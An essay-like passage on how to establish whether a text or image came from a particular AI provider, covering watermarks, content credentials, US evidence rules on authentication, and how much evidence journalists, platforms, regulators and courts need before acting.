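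1. The file has a valid credential, and the hash in the credential matches the file.
2. The file's watermark leads to a stored credential, and the hash in that credential matches the file.

Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the weaker ones. A watermark without a matching credential never qualifies as high-confidence. Investigators can weigh a weak signal against other evidence, while a member of the public may see only a label. Withholding weaker results from the public would prevent many reversal attacks, in which a trivial AI edit makes a real photograph look synthetic.

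The rule would also hide many correct results. A screenshot of a genuine ChatGPT picture has a different hash from the original, so a public checker that followed the rule would report nothing even if the watermark survived. Young and colleagues foresee a related problem. As credentials become common, viewers may start to distrust anything without one, including footage of human rights abuses filmed by people whose equipment doesn't sign recordings. The researchers suggest that tools might then also need to show when a file's origin can't be established.

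The analysis covers images, audio and video. Chat replies have no credentials, so under the same rule the public would never see a watermark result for text. That may be right while text watermarks can be forged, but the public would have no way to check most accusations about chatbots.

OpenAI's checking service for developers returns separate results for an image's credential and its SynthID watermark, with no overall verdict. The results can differ, as in the sample response, where the service finds a trusted credential but no watermark.

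If a file has a valid OpenAI credential but no detectable watermark, a checker should normally trust the credential. The matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since OpenAI signed it, so later editing can't have destroyed the watermark. Probably the tool never added one or the detector missed it.

The opposite result, a watermark and no credential, is much harder to interpret, because it could come from a screenshot of a genuine OpenAI picture or from a forged watermark on somebody else's picture. The investigator needs to find the original file to tell which.

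The conflict is greater when a picture has OpenAI's watermark but another company's credential. The service reports that it has not detected an OpenAI credential, but it can still identify the other issuer. If that issuer is a camera maker, someone may have edited a real photograph with an OpenAI tool or signed an AI picture as a photograph. A single score would hide this conflict, which is the investigator's most useful finding.

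### What American courts require

Before a jury can consider a screenshot, the party offering it must authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A user's testimony that they took the screenshot of the chatbot's reply is usually enough. The other side can still argue to the jury that the screenshot is fake.

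A detector's result may also be unreliable. Under Rule 902(13), a party can authenticate an electronic record with a written certificate instead of a live witness. But Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, stresses that this rule covers authenticity, not reliability. A certificate could establish that OpenAI's detector reported a match on 3 March, but not that the match was correct. Rule 901(b)(9), on the output of a process or system, blurs this distinction by calling for evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo warning the committee that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine-made records.

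If an expert witness relies on the detector, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is reliable. A non-expert witness may avoid that test. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Similarly, a claimant might testify that Claude recognised ChatGPT's style in a disputed text, without anyone having to explain how often Claude is wrong.

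A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI output to the expert standard even when no expert presents it. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 so that a party would ordinarily need an expert, but did not send it forward. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes a watermark detector that only counts favoured words.

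#### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee also has a working draft of a Rule 901(c), for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is a fabrication. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who was there would ordinarily fall short, because a good fake can fool that witness too.

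*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could satisfy the first step. They include a missing original file, inconsistent timestamps and independent evidence that contradicts the item. An AI company might meet this step with a log search that found no trace of the disputed exchange, if it also disclosed how complete the log was. The list also includes the fact that the person offering the item is known to use generative AI tools. This would be nearly worthless in a suit over a chatbot's reply, because every honest claimant has used such a tool.

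The draft has a larger gap for false attribution, because it covers only fabrication by generative AI. Someone can fake a ChatGPT conversation without generative AI by editing the text on a web page and taking a screenshot. Although the deception is the same, the ordinary low bar would still apply to that screenshot.

The committee's draft note also limits how far a company could exploit general doubt. It cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which a federal appeals court in 2019 upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. If a provider wanted to show a jury how researchers forge watermarks, it could face the same objection unless it had some reason to think the text in question was forged.

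#### Where the rules stood in 2026

Furman reported in May that the committee saw no need yet to adopt Rule 901(c), because few courts had faced the problem. Brinsa reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a survey had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That count leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa also describes a Texas case in which fabricated recordings from an informant led to an indictment. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey, and nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

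At the committee's meeting on 15 October, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She also said that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal check. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the rules assume, without saying so, that judges and juries can tell genuine media from synthetic (summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Even that ability would not be enough in disputes about a provider, because a juror who correctly recognised a text as AI-written would still not know which company's AI wrote it.

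New rules look some way off. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project. State courts have meanwhile begun to set their own limits. New York's highest court held that video clips were not authentic merely because they accurately showed a real place, according to *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*. In October, the law blog internetcases reported that the Iowa Supreme Court had refused to exclude a video just because a party suggested it could be a deepfake. Courts could sensibly apply both rulings to chatbot screenshots. They could require more than a few correct details, since a forger can copy the interface perfectly. But they could also decline to exclude a screenshot merely because it might be forged, since an honest user may have nothing else to show.

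### How much is enough

The right amount of evidence depends on what someone plans to do with it. If $c$ is the harm of blaming the provider wrongly and $m$ is the harm of failing to act on a genuine output, acting does less harm on average when the probability that the output is genuine is above

$$\frac{c}{c+m}.$$

The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 90% if a wrongful accusation is nine times as bad as the other harm. The diet plan passes the first threshold on the watermark match alone, but needs the log entry to pass the second. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why one body can reasonably act on evidence that another should reject.

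A newspaper can adjust its claim to fit its evidence. To report that a text carries Claude's watermark, it needs only a result from someone with access to the detector. To report that Claude told people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, it needs the prompt and either a share link that the reporter has opened, a log entry, or the company's admission. A screenshot or a judgement of style should be enough to investigate the accusation but not to publish it as fact.

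An account ban needs evidence about a person, which a watermark match usually can't provide. If the company wants to ban whoever generated the diet plan, the log can identify an account, but a thief may have been using it, so the company should let the account holder reply. If the account looks dangerous, the company can suspend it immediately on weaker evidence, because a suspension can be reversed. Permanent bans need more care, because even if each ban is 99% likely to be correct, about 100 of every 10,000 people banned will be innocent.

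A social network shouldn't ban the person who posted the diet plan for forgery just because the company found no log entry. With half the records deleted, the text in the example was still 75% likely to be genuine, so the ban would probably punish someone for an accurate report.

A regulator can open an inquiry on much weaker evidence than it needs to reach a finding. Similar reports from several unconnected users should be enough, even without a watermark match, because the regulator can then ask for the logs. It should ask for them privately where it can, since news of an inquiry can damage a company before anyone has checked the facts. Before concluding that the model was responsible, it should examine the records itself or send an independent expert to do so, rather than rely on the company's summary of its own search.

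In a civil case, 86% is more than the claimant needs to prove that the model generated the text. But that figure depends on forgeries being uncommon, and instead of assuming this, the court can usually order the company to search its log under supervision. A court should decide on a watermark match alone only if the log no longer exists. It should then ask when and why the company deleted the log, because routine deletion before anyone complained is much less suspicious than deletion afterwards.

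### One strict standard or several

The best argument for a single strict standard is that weak evidence tends to spread. A newspaper reports a match in cautious words, an incident database records it as a failure of the company's model, and a regulator cites the database. By the time the claim reaches a court, it seems to have three independent sources, although all three rest on one detector result. If everyone had to meet the same high standard, this could not happen. A single standard would also be easier for the public to understand, and accusers couldn't seek out the institution with the lowest standard.

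Strict proof of what a chatbot wrote nearly always requires the provider's records. If journalists and regulators needed a log entry before they could act, a company could block most accusations by deleting its logs early and refusing access to its detector. A user who received dangerous advice and kept only a screenshot would have no recourse, and the same advice might reach other people. A strict standard for opening an inquiry would also be circular, because regulators get the evidence through the inquiry.

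Graded standards are therefore better, provided that everyone who repeats the claim also states the evidence for it and who checked that evidence. A judge could then see that three reports rest on a single match, and order a search of the log.
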